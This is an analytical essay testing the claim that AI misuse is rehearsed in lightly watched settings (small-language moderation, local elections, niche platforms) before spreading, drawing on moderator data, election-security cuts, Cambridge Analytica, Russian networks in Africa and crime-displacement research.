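# Low-oversight settings as proving grounds for AI misuse

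## The claim, and who watches for misuse

AI misuse is the deliberate use of artificial intelligence to deceive, defraud, manipulate or otherwise harm people. The companies that build AI models, the platforms that carry their output, governments, journalists and researchers all watch for it, but they watch some settings more closely than others. A US presidential election draws intelligence briefings and large newsrooms, while a general election in Malta, a scam in Latvian or a small messaging service gets much less scrutiny.

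The proving-ground claim, which starts from that difference, is that people who misuse AI test their methods where few are watching, learn what works, and then take the improved methods to the places they care about most. If this is true, small settings give early warning, and there is a good case for sentinel monitoring, which means regularly checking a few chosen small settings to warn the rest. Otherwise, the same checks might still protect the people who live in those settings, but they would predict little about anywhere else.

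### Four premises

The claim bundles together four statements:

1. Some settings have thin oversight.
2. Malicious actors use AI in those settings earlier than elsewhere.
3. They do so at least partly to learn.
4. What they learn then moves to closely watched settings.

Someone could accept the first two and reject the others. For example, a gang might use cloned voices to cheat pensioners in one small country. If the gang is practising for a later campaign in Germany, the country is a proving ground, a setting where an actor tries out a tactic in order to use an improved version elsewhere. If the gang chose the country only because its banks rarely stop suspicious transfers, it is a soft target, a setting that actors attack for its own sake because its defences are weak. If the gang's members simply live there and speak the language, it is their home market, whatever its level of oversight.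 If they moved there after German banks tightened their checks, this is displacement, the movement of abuse to another place, target or method after enforcement gets stricter. The calls are the same in all four cases, but only the first case fits the whole claim.

The premise about timing is also hard to test. It concerns when someone first used a tactic, but the public record mostly shows when someone else later noticed and reported it. That delay is longer where oversight is thin, so early misuse is hardest to date in the places where the claim predicts it.

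Whether AI companies can detect misuse in these settings is a separate question from whether people test misuse there. Misuse monitoring is the set of automated and human checks that an AI company runs for harmful use of its models. Much of it relies on classifiers, which are models that sort text or images into categories such as harmful and harmless. Its coverage is the share of real misuse in a setting that it detects. Coverage in Latvian, for example, could be good or poor regardless of how much testing happens in Latvian.

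### Influence operations, fraud and spam

An influence operation is a deceptive, coordinated effort to sway opinion while hiding who is behind it. One example comes from Hungary's election in spring 2026. Investigators found hundreds of coordinated TikTok accounts, all created that March, on which AI personas attacked the opposition party Tisza, according to *Four General Elections, Four Information Battlegrounds* (Cesarini, 2026), written for the European Digital Media Observatory, a network of fact-checkers and researchers. One persona was an avatar of the party's leader, Péter Magyar, supposedly on truth serum. An avatar that viewers mistook for the real Magyar would be a deepfake, which is AI-generated or AI-altered audio, image or video that passes for a recording of a real person.

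Fraud is deception for money, as when a caller clones a grandson's voice and asks for bail. Spam is unwanted or worthless material in bulk, such as a website whose owner has a model write thousands of articles a day to collect advertising income. The motives matter for the claim because an influence operator usually wants to reach one particular electorate, while a fraudster will take money from anybody. A spammer needs volume, which is hard to get in a language with few speakers.

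Investigators often rate influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo, who has tracked such operations for years, proposed in 2020. Its six categories measure how far an operation has spread beyond its own accounts. In Category 1, the material stays inside one community on one platform. In Category 2, it either reaches other communities on that platform or appears on several platforms without catching on. In Category 3, it appears on several platforms and catches on in more than one. In Category 4, mainstream media pick up the story, and in Category 5, celebrities or other prominent people pass it on. In Category 6, the operation provokes a policy response or some other concrete action, or carries a call for violence. Because the scale rates only spread, an operation widely covered in Malta's newspapers could be rated Category 4 even if nobody else had heard of it besides their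 readers.

### Oversight as a product of two chances

Oversight is the chance that someone notices misuse in a setting and acts on it. It has two factors:

oversight = chance that someone notices × chance that a consequence follows

A low-oversight setting is a place, language, election or platform where misuse is much less likely to be detected and acted on than in a closely watched setting, such as a US presidential election or English-language content on a major platform. Oversight can be low because misuse is unlikely to be detected or because no one is likely to act once it is. For example, when a researcher documents a network that no platform will remove, detection has improved but the chance of action is still near zero.

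Four groups can notice misuse: AI companies, platforms, public authorities, and journalists and researchers. The AI company is closest to the source because it can see what users ask its model to write. It loses that view when users download an open-weight model, whose files anyone can run on their own. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which small open-weight models on ordinary hardware cut the time and cost of writing short political posts in the voice of an invented person, though nobody has yet tested them in a coordinated campaign. The platform that carries the content sees accounts, posting patterns and user complaints, and it can delete content. Public authorities, including police, regulators, election offices and intelligence agencies, have legal powers and sometimes secret information. Journalists and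 researchers have neither and rely mainly on publicity.

If the layers worked independently, the chance that at least one of them would notice and act is

1 − (1 − n₁c₁)(1 − n₂c₂)(1 − n₃c₃)(1 − n₄c₄)

where n is a layer's chance of noticing and c its chance of acting on what it notices. Some invented numbers give a feel for this. Suppose the AI company notices 10% of cases and acts on 80% of those, the platform notices 30% and acts on half, the authorities notice 5% and act on 40%, and journalists notice 20% and get a result a quarter of the time. Total oversight is then about 27%. Now let the platform lose its only speakers of the local language, so that it notices 2% instead of 30%. The total drops to about 15%, although three layers have not changed at all.

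In practice, the layers depend on one another, so losing one can do more damage than this arithmetic suggests. The FBI used to run a task force that investigated foreign deception operations and shared what it learned with state and local officials and social media companies. The bureau closed it early in the second Trump administration, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump Administration Cuts Make Elections More Vulnerable to Foreign Influence and Disinformation* (2026), so those officials and companies lost a source of tips.

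These probabilities can't be measured directly, because an estimate would need a count of the misuse that nobody caught. The available evidence is about inputs (staff, budgets, access to data), which are a rough guide. An office with no Estonian speakers will probably miss misuse in Estonian, but an office with twenty may still miss it.

### Moderators and small languages

The best numbers come from the European Union, whose Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the Union to state how many people they assign to content moderation in each official language (DFRLab, *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures*, 2023). *Is There a Human in the Loop?* (2024), by the Center for Social Media, Tech and Democracy, a Danish government body, compares eight platforms. These are its figures for ten of the 24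 languages on the biggest services.

| Language | Facebook and Instagram (joint) | TikTok | YouTube | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maltese | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Irish | 39 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Latvian | 2 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Estonian | 3 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Danish | 6 | 27 | 18 | 0 |
| Bulgarian | 20 | 43 | 19 | 0 |
| Dutch | 52 | 162 | 132 | 1 |
| Polish | 66 | 201 | 353 | 0 |
| German | 223 | 837 | 352 | 61 |
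| English | 98 | 2,334 | 17,507 | 1,570 |

The Danish study checked whether platforms' small Danish-speaking moderation teams were proportionate to their user numbers and found no consistent ratio across platforms. TikTok had one Danish-speaking moderator for about 52,000 users, YouTube one for about 290,000 and Facebook one for about 730,000. Facebook's true ratio was probably worse, since its six moderators also covered Instagram.

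Platforms' counts of moderators by language need careful reading, because a person who speaks three languages may be counted three times and English-speaking staff may serve the whole world. Platforms also do not say how much of the content in each language moderators see. User numbers can be unreliable too. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026), an audit of the first reports that followed the EU's new common template, found that YouTube claimed 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, a country of 18 million people. All eight platforms examined had problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency or completeness.

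Later filings show some improvement for the languages with the fewest staff. INACH's *Overview of the latest transparency reports under the DSA*, from a network of groups that work against online hate, lists Meta's numbers as of February 2025: 39 people for Danish, 55 for Bulgarian, 6 for Estonian, 4 for Latvian and still only one for Maltese. YouTube's count for English fell to 4,187, while 5,747 people were now listed under a category for material that requires no language skills. A change that large looks more like a new way of counting than mass layoffs, though YouTube's figures alone are not enough to confirm this.

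TikTok's total moderation staff, by contrast, has fallen. Euronews (2024) reported 6,354 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2024, none of them for Maltese or Irish. By the first half of 2026 there were 3,738 for 189 million monthly users, according to a filing reported by Social Media Today. TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in those six months, 94.1% of them automatically and without human review, so head counts measure only part of its moderation. On Instagram, the campaign group Digitalt Ansvar measured a 74% fall in moderation in the EU during 2025, which the Danish Ministry of Higher Education and Science's *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* attributes to changes in Meta's policies and approach. That decline covers the whole EU, including its most widely spoken languages.

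Automation might make the shortage of Maltese speakers matter less, if the automated systems read Maltese well. Outsiders have trouble checking. *Trading nuance for scale?*, a study of 439 million moderation decisions in the EU's public database, found that platforms made the vast majority automatically and applied them uniformly across the Union, and that the database lacks language-specific data. (How accurate AI companies' own classifiers are in small languages is a related problem with evidence of its own.)

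Moderators per post is a better measure than moderators per user. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* uses the EU filings to calculate it, and finds that widely spoken languages can be thinly moderated too. On this measure, Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic get on average 7.5% of English's allocation on X and 55% on YouTube. The Media Leader notes in its account of the study that Italian and Bulgarian have a similar number of moderators on X, although posts in Italian are 78 times more common. Bulgarian therefore has far more moderators per post, though a team of one or two people may still struggle to cover nights, holidays and sick days.

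### Outside Europe

Documents that former employee Frances Haugen took from Facebook, which news organisations reported on in October 2021, describe how staff sorted countries into tiers for election protection at the end of 2019. Brazil, India and the United States were in tier zero, with "war rooms" and continuous monitoring. Germany, Indonesia, Iran, Israel and Italy were in tier one, and 22 more countries were in tier two. All other countries were in tier three, where the company looked at election material only if a moderator escalated it. The documents do not show how Meta ranks countries today, but they are unusually direct evidence of its priorities at the time, because they record what the company meant to do and not just how many people it hired.

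A country's high tier did not mean good service in all its languages. Tamil is a major language of India and Sri Lanka, yet moderation fails its speakers, as Tech Policy Press' *Lost in Translation* describes, drawing on a survey of 147 frequent users and 17 interviews with moderators, company representatives and digital rights groups. That work is part of a longer project, the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Content Moderation in the Global South*, which over 18 months examined Tamil, Kiswahili, the Arabic dialects of the Maghreb, and Quechua, an indigenous language of South America. All of these languages are short of training data for AI models.

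*Think Outside the Data* (2025) argues that more text would leave much of the moderation problem in place, because companies put little money into moderation for unprofitable markets and because designers built the models around English, which differs greatly from many other languages in how it handles word endings and mixed-language sentences. As a result, harmful posts often stay up, and the systems also delete harmless ones, as the paper points out. *Inequalities and Content Moderation* likewise traces the neglect of African markets to profit, since companies treat them as marginal and assign them too few people and too little technology. Studies of this sort rely heavily on interviews, which are good for showing how moderation fails but can't measure what share of misuse it misses.

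The other layers may be weak in the same places. Badji and co-workers found that in Mali and Ethiopia, pressure on fact-checkers and difficulty reaching reliable sources can steer them away from sensitive political claims, the kind an influence operation would most likely push. Schroeder and colleagues, who report this, also cite a review of English-language research on AI and disinformation that found a strong focus on US events and little attention to Africa. They add that low internet use limits the danger, because an online campaign reaches fewer people directly. About 36% of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, compared with 74% worldwide. A campaign may still reach the journalists and officials whom everyone else listens to.

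### Small platforms

Niche platforms often publish no figures on how many moderators they have for each language. The EU requires this breakdown only from platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU. Even among those platforms, the less central ones cover fewer languages. The Center for Social Media, Tech and Democracy found that Snapchat had moderators for 12 of the EU's 24 official languages, Pinterest for 11 and LinkedIn for 9.

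The messaging service Telegram is well known, but it falls outside the act's strictest obligations. It was the main weak spot in Bulgaria during the 2026 election campaign. According to Cesarini, researchers there detected nearly 49,000 posts across 42 coordinated channels, with volume up 75% from February to March. The research monitoring was working, but Telegram had no strong legal duty to respond.

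The same researchers had the opposite problem on Facebook, where Meta's tool for outside researchers shows only pages with at least 15,000 followers and profiles with at least 25,000. In Bulgaria, that cut-off hid 291 election posts by 210 sources, which together had more than 12 million views. A threshold that seems modest in a large country can hide much of a small country's political content. Access is also a complaint in large countries. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*, a law firm's summary, reports the European Commission's preliminary view that both companies failed to give researchers adequate access to public data.

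### Local elections and the American retreat

Thousands of local offices run elections in the United States. Russia's interference in 2016 exposed how little those offices told one another about threats. Congress then created the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in 2018, and the federal government funded the EI-ISAC, a network that helped election offices share information and gave them security tools and advice, for its first seven years. The Trump administration ended that funding in 2025, as OPB's *Voting officials fear DHS may actually be a threat to elections* (2026) reports.

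For a small county, this was most of the outside help available. In 2023 and 2024 CISA carried out more than 700 cybersecurity assessments and more than 1,300 physical ones for local election jurisdictions, according to testimony in *Written Statement of Lawrence D. Norden* (Norden, 2026). Norden is a vice president of the Brennan Center, a law institute that has criticised the cuts. In the Center's 2026 survey of local election officials, 75% said their state or local government had provided no extra resources to make up for the cuts, and 6% said the state and local response had fully closed the gap. Most officials (89%) planned to coordinate with at least one other state or local agency, and at least 13 states had paid for statewide memberships in a sister network. *Renewed CISA support comes too late for midterm prep* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported warnings from officials that staffing cuts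 had left smaller jurisdictions with fewer resources.

Local elections lost federal attention first. In November 2025, when voters were choosing state and local officials, CISA did not open the monitoring room it had run in every previous election cycle, according to Axios' *Election security cutbacks force local officials to go it alone* (2025). A year later, CISA had also pulled back from the midterms, which decide control of Congress. NOTUS's *States Are Struggling to Replace the Election Cybersecurity Infrastructure Trump Dismantled* cites three state officials who said that CISA had stopped providing election-focused support. One of the agency's first broad calls with the states took place 85 days before the vote, according to Landers' *State voting officials join CISA security call with election 85 days away*. On the eve of the election, The New York Times expected the agency to be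 "largely absent", as quoted in Political Wire's *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

The cuts to units that tracked foreign influence bear more directly on AI-made propaganda than much of the above, which concerns hacking and broken machines. According to the Brennan Center, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence shed more than 500 people, about 30% of its staff, between January and August 2025, and then announced that it would scale back its centre on foreign influence. The Center also lists CISA's loss of about a third of its workforce, reportedly including more than a dozen people who monitored foreign disinformation in elections, and the State Department's closure of its own unit against foreign propaganda. Three weeks before the vote, *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported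 that federal cooperation with industry had suffered along with cooperation with the states.

A loss of trust can also delay warnings. In June 2025, hackers broke into Arizona's online portal for political candidates and replaced the candidates' photographs with images of Ayatollah Khomeini. The state's top election official began investigating at once but delayed telling CISA, having lost confidence in the agency, according to Norden.

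### Cases that resist the label

The midterms are hard to classify. Intelligence agencies kept watching for foreign threats. The Record's *ODNI taps officials to coordinate response to foreign election threats* reports that the director of national intelligence named two officials to coordinate work on them. The National Security Agency also had an election lead, as KION reported, even though the agencies' annual threat assessment left out foreign threats to US elections for the first time since the Russian operation of 2016. CNN, quoted in Political Wire's *Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats* (2026), found that the agencies were tracking familiar efforts by Russia, China and Iran but had trouble passing what they knew to election officials, because the channels were at their weakest since 2016. In the product above, the chance of noticing stayed fairly high while the chance of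 a consequence fell, so a House race in that election was in one respect a low-oversight setting, even though it was national news.

Taiwan's local elections, for mayors and councillors, have relatively high oversight, since the security services watch them for Chinese interference and a deepfake law covers them. An election's size is therefore a poor guide to how closely it is watched.

X's *DSA Transparency Report* for an April-to-September period lists 1,275 moderators, 1,117 of them with English as their primary working language. It lists one moderator for Polish, as a secondary language, and none for Dutch, although X had 9.1 million monthly users in Poland and 8.4 million in the Netherlands (both totals include people who were not logged in). X's first report under the act showed a similar gap, with 2,294 moderators in total and one each for Polish, Dutch, Croatian and Latvian, by Daily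 Dot's count. Both Poland and the Netherlands have national newsrooms and fact-checkers, however. A Polish-language campaign on X might therefore run for weeks without meeting a moderator who could read it and still be exposed in a Warsaw newspaper. X in Poland is lightly watched for an operator who fears only losing accounts, but not for one who fears exposure.

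## Testing a tactic, choosing an easy target, or starting at home

To tell a proving ground from a soft target, a home market or displacement, an investigator has to look at what the people behind a tactic did before and after using it, where they live and what records they kept.

| Explanation | Motive | Traces it should leave | What would rule it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving ground | To improve a tactic for use elsewhere | The actor measures results, changes the tactic and later uses the new version in another setting | The actor had already used the finished version in the main setting |
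| Soft target | Money, votes or influence in the setting itself | Effort matches the local gain and lasts as long as it pays; the actor also hits other places with weak defences | The setting held nothing the actor wanted |
| Home market | Convenience, local clients or a stake in local politics | The operators live there, speak the language well and get paid there | The operators live elsewhere and have no ties to the setting |
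| Displacement | To escape enforcement | Abuse falls in one place soon after enforcement tightens, and the same actor then appears in another | The actor was just as busy in the small setting before enforcement changed |

Measuring results is weak evidence that an actor is testing a tactic for use elsewhere, since a spammer with no plans beyond Latvia will still compare headlines to see which ones earn more clicks there. The clearest sign of a proving ground is that the same actor later uses an altered version of the tactic in another place. A failed test may have no sequel, so an investigator could easily mistake it for an attack on an easy target. An investigator could just as easily mistake an attack on an easy target for a test, because almost any tactic eventually turns up somewhere else, and someone who expects a sequel will find one. Requiring evidence that the same actor was behind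 both uses guards against this second mistake, but throwaway accounts are hard to link across two countries. The order of events is also hard to establish, since most recorded dates are dates of detection.

More than one explanation can be true of the same case. Suppose a consultant takes a paid job in a mayoral race, notices that one kind of video works well, and sells it to a presidential candidate two years later. The proving-ground claim is only partly right here, because the tactic moved to a closely watched setting but the consultant took the first job for the fee, not to learn what works.

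Starting in a home market is probably common. For *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India around the countries' 2024 elections. Many of the Indian interviewees used AI to make political material for Indian audiences, and they often left it obvious that the material was AI-generated because they feared prosecution or losing future work. AI also made it easier for them to work away from home. One North Indian consultant could hire staff in regions whose languages he did not speak, because they used ChatGPT to translate for him.

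The founder of Taiwan AI Labs, a research group, described suspicious accounts that joined arguments on a Taiwanese forum and arguments in English in the United States at the same time. If he is right, their operators did not wait for results from one place before starting in the other.

### Cambridge Analytica and the "petri dish"

The proving-ground idea is older than generative AI. Its best-known account comes from Christopher Wylie, a former research director of the British military contractor SCL Group and its offshoot Cambridge Analytica. Cambridge Analytica was the political consultancy at the centre of a 2018 scandal over Facebook users' data. Wylie told Rappler, a Philippine news site, that the company had tried out ideas in Southeast Asia, Africa and the Caribbean before using them in the West. He said countries with weak media and widespread corruption were an "ideal petri dish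 type situation" because nobody would catch a failed attempt, and the company could repeat a successful one elsewhere.

That covers every part of the claim, including the intent to learn. But Wylie did not name a technique that had gone through all the steps. When asked about SCL's supposed partner in the Philippines, he said he had not worked there and did not want to speculate. That firm's former president told Rappler that it was not an affiliate and that exploratory talks with SCL had come to nothing. A member of Rodrigo Duterte's 2016 presidential campaign denied working with SCL or Cambridge Analytica, but said that a talk by Cambridge Analytica's chief executive, Alexander Nix, had "influenced" the campaign's social media strategy. If so, at least one idea went from London to Manila rather than the reverse.

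Wylie gave a second motive in the same interview, the choice of an easy target. He said the company made its money by going into countries where it was easy to get away with things and backing politicians who would later return the favour. He had told British MPs much the same in the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2018), saying that the profit in such countries came more from brokering influence after an election than from the campaign. The projects he described to the committee in *A Response to Misstatements in Relation to Cambridge Analytica* also had local aims. He alleged that the firm made a violent video in 2015 to keep supporters of one Nigerian presidential candidate from voting, and that it arranged a health ministry project in Ghana as a prelude to an election campaign there.

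Wylie's testimony suggests that people moved from lightly watched elections to a very closely watched one, the 2016 Brexit referendum. He testified that AggregateIQ, a Canadian software company, worked on the Nigerian campaign and then received 40% of the money spent by Vote Leave, the official campaign for Brexit. He added that Vote Leave's chief technology officer had worked on SCL projects in Trinidad and Antigua. AggregateIQ has said that it was never part of SCL or Cambridge Analytica.

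It is much less clear that a tested technique moved with them. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO (2020), examined 42 laptops and computers, 31 servers and more than 300,000 documents. It found that AggregateIQ had targeted its referendum advertisements with Facebook's standard tools, in some cases using lists that the campaigns supplied. Any advertiser could have done this without first testing it in Nigeria.

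The ICO also found nothing special in SCL's own methods, which were mostly well-known processes run on widely available software. SCL's staff doubted the accuracy of the company's predictions and worried about what its leaders were telling the public. The SCL tests that the ICO could reconstruct were desk work, in which analysts compared machine-learning models to see which predicted best on a given dataset. Most of the personal data the company bought was about American voters. Wylie's testimony is consistent with these findings. He said that SCL had no data assets before he arrived in 2013 and that the methods for its American project came out of research at the University of Cambridge.

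The regulator was investigating the use of personal data, so it could have missed an experiment in Kenya or Trinidad that used none. Still, the claim that the company rehearsed in poor countries rests mostly on Wylie's word. The Facebook data collected by an outside researcher's app adds little support. It covered 87 million users, including the 1.2 million in the Philippines whom people cite as evidence, but the app gathered data on its users' friends all over the world, and SCL's contract with the researcher's company paid for data on US voters.

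### "Patient zero"

In 2018 Katie Harbath, Facebook's public policy director for global elections, called the Philippines "patient zero" for the manipulation of elections through social media. According to BuzzFeed News, she reasoned that Duterte won first, the Brexit vote followed a month later, and Donald Trump was then nominated and elected. The term "patient zero" implies that the manipulation spread from the Philippines to the other countries, but her argument rests only on the order of events.

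A month is also very little time for anyone to learn from a campaign. The Brexit and Trump campaigns were well under way when Duterte won in May 2016. AggregateIQ had built SCL's campaign software for the 2014 US midterms, according to the ICO. Wylie wrote that Nix discussed Facebook-derived data with Trump's future campaign manager in spring 2015. Nix met Duterte's staff in the Philippines at the end of 2015. SCL may have been active there much earlier. It claimed on its website in 2010 that it had run a campaign for a Philippine presidential candidate, but it did not name the candidate, and the winner's campaign manager denied any connection.

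The Philippine operation looks more like a case of starting at home. An AsiaGlobal Online article by researchers who studied the people behind the troll accounts explains that Duterte was an outsider without much money, and that social media was at first a way to save on campaigning. The people behind the accounts worked in local creative industries in which disinformation was already a normal, professional line of work. The Government of Canada's *From 'likes' to leaders* describes how Rappler's journalists documented a network that aimed to elect and support Duterte, spending three months tracing 26 of its fake accounts by hand. That is strong evidence of an organised operation, and its purpose was entirely domestic.

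NATO StratCom COE, a research centre on strategic communications, treats the export of these methods as a possibility, saying the damage would grow if Philippine disinformation workers sold their services abroad. It also says that many election safeguards were tested in the Philippines for use in other countries. On this evidence, the Philippines served most clearly as a proving ground for election safeguards.

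### Russian networks in Africa

Facebook removed three networks of pages and accounts in October 2019 that had targeted African countries. It linked them to Yevgeny Prigozhin, a Russian oligarch whom US prosecutors had charged over interference in the 2016 election. The New York Times' *Russia Tests New Disinformation Tactics in Africa to Expand Influence* presented the campaign as part of how Russian techniques were evolving ahead of the 2020 US election.

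The researchers who analysed the networks emphasised Russia's aims in Africa. *Evidence of Russia-Linked Influence Operations in Africa* (Grossman, Bush and DiResta, 2019) examined 73 Facebook pages and 7 Instagram accounts. The pages had 1.72 million likes, though some people probably liked several pages, and published 8,900 posts in October 2019 alone. It attributes Russia's expansion on the continent to its wish for great-power status and for business that would soften the effect of sanctions. Grossman later made the point in the title of a newspaper article, *Russia wants more influence in Africa. It's using disinformation to get there*. The Libyan pages promoted two political figures whom Russia supported. The Sudanese pages mostly backed whichever government was in power. Prigozhin had received mining rights in Sudan, which gave him a reason to want friendly coverage there regardless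 of any operation in the United States.

The campaign's apparent use of subcontractors could have been an experiment. All eleven Libyan pages had administrators in Egypt and none in Libya, and a person connected with them was associated with a marketing firm and appeared to come from the region. Grossman and colleagues inferred that the Wagner Group, the mercenary organisation tied to Prigozhin, might have hired subcontractors to hide its role. Grossman called this "the franchising of disinformation operations", as quoted in Coda Story's *The Russian disinformation machine turns its attention to Africa*.

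In March 2020 Facebook took down a similar network that people in Ghana and Nigeria were running on behalf of people in Russia, mainly for an American audience. This fits the idea that the work in Libya or Sudan was a rehearsal, but doesn't by itself show that it was, and Prigozhin's operation had targeted Americans before it turned to Africa. The earliest advertisement Facebook found in the African campaign dated from April 2018, and total advertising spending was about $77,000, according to StopFake. Such a small budget would suit either a trial or a cheap local campaign.

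### When to use a tactic that wears out

None of these cases settles whether a sensible actor would bother to test. Some tactics stop working once defenders know about them, so whoever has one must decide when to spend it. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, built a model of this decision for what they call a cyber resource, meaning any way to exploit a particular weakness in a target's computers. The actor considers three things:

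- **Stakes** are what the actor would gain by using the resource now. The actor knows today's stakes but, for the future, only how often high and low stakes come up.
- **Stealth** (S) is the chance that the resource will still work in the next period if the actor uses it now.
- **Persistence** (P) is the chance that it will still work in the next period if the actor leaves it alone.

The best policy is a threshold rule: use the resource whenever the stakes reach some level T, and otherwise wait. If p is the chance that the stakes reach T, G the average gain when they do, and w the discount for waiting one period, then the value V of owning the resource is

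V = p(G + wSV) + (1 − p)wPV

The first term covers periods when the actor uses the resource, collects G and keeps it with probability S. The second covers periods of waiting. Solving for V gives

V = pG / [1 − wP + pw(P − S)]

and the best threshold is the one that makes V largest.

Axelrod and Iliev illustrate this with a die whose roll sets the stakes each year, from 1 to 6, and a discount of 0.9. With persistence at 0.8 and stealth at 0.4, an actor who uses the resource on every roll gets a value of 5.47, and one who holds out for a six gets only 2.94. The best policy is to act on a three or higher, which is worth 5.77. The actor should use the resource immediately if persistence is only 0.1, because it will probably be useless next year anyway, or if stealth is as high as persistence, because using it then makes it no less likely to survive. Waiting is more worthwhile when a few events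 matter far more than the rest. If the six faces are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, with persistence at 0.8 and stealth at 0.4, the best policy is to wait for at least an 8, which means skipping half of the rolls.

Two of the paper's cases show how the parts combine. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, relied on four previously unknown software flaws, so its persistence was probably low and its makers had good reason to use it quickly. China cut off rare-earth exports in 2010 after Japan detained the captain of a fishing trawler. It got the captain back, but other countries then invested in their own production. The authors think China would have done better to save this pressure for a more important dispute, because its hold on the market would probably have lasted for years.

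Stealth depends on the target's vigilance as well as on the resource. A tactic lasts longer against people who aren't looking, so the threshold for using it on them is lower. An actor who follows the model will therefore use tactics early in low-oversight settings, and for small gains, even without trying to learn anything. Both the proving-ground claim and the soft-target explanation therefore predict early use in a small setting.

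Criminals who live off stolen card details face roughly constant stakes, and Axelrod and Iliev conclude that they should use a resource as soon as possible and for as long as possible. Most fraudsters are probably in that position. Someone who wants to sway a presidential election every four years faces very uneven stakes, and so has more reason to keep a good tactic secret and less reason to try it in a small town first.

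Cheap AI tools may lead all attackers to use their tactics sooner. In the paper, a software flaw's persistence falls when more people search for flaws, because someone else may find the same one and sell it to the target. Likewise, an attacker has little reason to save a voice-cloning trick that many other people can think of.

### When testing pays

In Axelrod and Iliev's model, using the resource doesn't improve it. A case for testing must also assume that the actor learns something. An example with invented numbers shows how much the actor has to learn.

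Suppose that an actor's main target is worth 100 and a small target is worth 5. An untested tactic succeeds 30% of the time. A trial on the small target would let the actor raise that to 50%, but the delay would multiply the later gain by 0.9. With probability b, the trial would also expose the tactic and make it worthless against the main target.

Use at once: 0.3 × 100 = 30

Test first: 0.3 × 5 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 100 × (1 − b) = 1.5 + 45(1 − b)

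Testing is worthwhile if b is below about 0.37, so an actor with this much to learn can accept a substantial risk. If the trial raises success only to 33%, the second line becomes 1.5 + 29.7(1 − b), and testing is worthwhile only if b is below about 0.04. If it raises success only to 31%, testing is a mistake even when exposure is impossible, because the actor loses more from the delay than it gains from the trial.

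Delay alone can also be enough to rule out testing. With a discount of 0.6 instead of 0.9, even the large improvement to 50% justifies testing only if b is below 0.05. An operator with an election three weeks away may have no time to test.

The chance b is smaller than the chance that somebody notices the trial, because a warning must also reach the people who protect the main target before the attack. If someone notices 30% of the time and a warning arrives in time in half of those cases, b is 0.15. Testing is then worthwhile for the actor who gets to 50% but not for the one who gets to 33%. Better monitoring of small settings would raise b and might deter some actors from testing, but only if the monitors pass on what they find.

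AI weakens the case for testing a tactic somewhere else first, because each attempt takes so little effort. An operator who wants to influence Germans can have a model write a hundred versions of a post, publish them all in Germany and keep the ones that spread. The results would also be more reliable than those from a test in Latvia, since Latvians may react differently. Daepp and colleagues point out that content farms, which build online audiences to sell them or earn advertising income, could use AI to test a wider variety of messages and see what catches different users' attention.

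A defender of the proving-ground claim can reply that testing on the main target risks exposure. If a platform finds the hundred posts, the operator may lose accounts that took years to build, and investigators may publish details that help others catch the next attempt. How much this hurts depends on the operator. One Indian influencer in Daepp and colleagues' study had turned his Instagram page into a career and said that a reputation for shady work would end it. Anonymous troll groups and content farms lose much less by testing on the audience they want, because they can rename an account, delete its old posts and carry on.

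The low oversight that makes a trial safe also makes it less informative. Suppose that a network posts in Dutch on X for a month and keeps all its accounts. Its operator has learned almost nothing about whether accounts posting in English would survive, because X listed no Dutch-speaking moderators and more than 1,100 whose main working language was English. Automated moderation is a partial exception. The study of 439 million moderation decisions found that platforms apply it uniformly across the European Union, so a video that gets past the filters in Malta might also get past them in Germany. An operator could also learn which stories people find convincing, if the two audiences are alike. Testing elsewhere therefore makes sense only for a fairly narrow group of actors, those with valuable accounts to protect and access to a small audience that resembles the large one.

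### Whether crime moves when enforcement tightens

Displacement has much more evidence behind it than testing, because criminologists have long asked whether crime moves when it becomes harder to commit. In 2009 Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which means changing a place or an object to make crime harder or riskier, for example with better locks or lighting. They found displacement in 26% of the evaluations' 574 separate checks for side effects, and in 27% they found the opposite, a "diffusion of benefit", in which crime also fell where the new measures did not apply.

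The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing breaks the results down by type.

| Type of displacement | What changes | Checks | Displacement found | Diffusion of benefit found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Offence | Kind of crime | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | Victim or object | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Tactical | Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Temporal | Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |

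Crime moving to another place is the type of displacement that matters most for small countries and small platforms. It was among the less common results, and benefits spread to nearby places more often than crime did. Where displacement occurred, it tended to be smaller than the gains from the measure.

These percentages are the share of checks in which two reviewers recorded evidence "consistent with" displacement, so 26% does not mean that 26% of the crime moved. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* advises readers to treat the results as a general guide. The rate for temporal displacement, the highest of the five, is based on only 31 checks.

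It is also uncertain how far findings about burglary and car theft apply to AI misuse. Displacement may well be more common online (scam advertisements offer some evidence of it), because a scammer can open an account in another country within minutes, while a burglar has to travel to another neighbourhood. The benefits of enforcement may also spread more easily, since a platform that deletes an operator's accounts usually deletes them for every country. At the least, the review is a reason not to assume that tighter enforcement in Germany pushes abuse into Latvia. An investigator who suspects this should first check whether abuse fell in Germany.

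### Starting in large centres

Diffusion research, the study of how innovations spread, offers a rival prediction about the direction in which they move. In what geographers call hierarchical diffusion, a new product or practice starts in the largest cities, moves to mid-sized ones and reaches small places last. Big cities have more potential inventors and adopters, more contact among them and more customers over whom to spread the initial cost.

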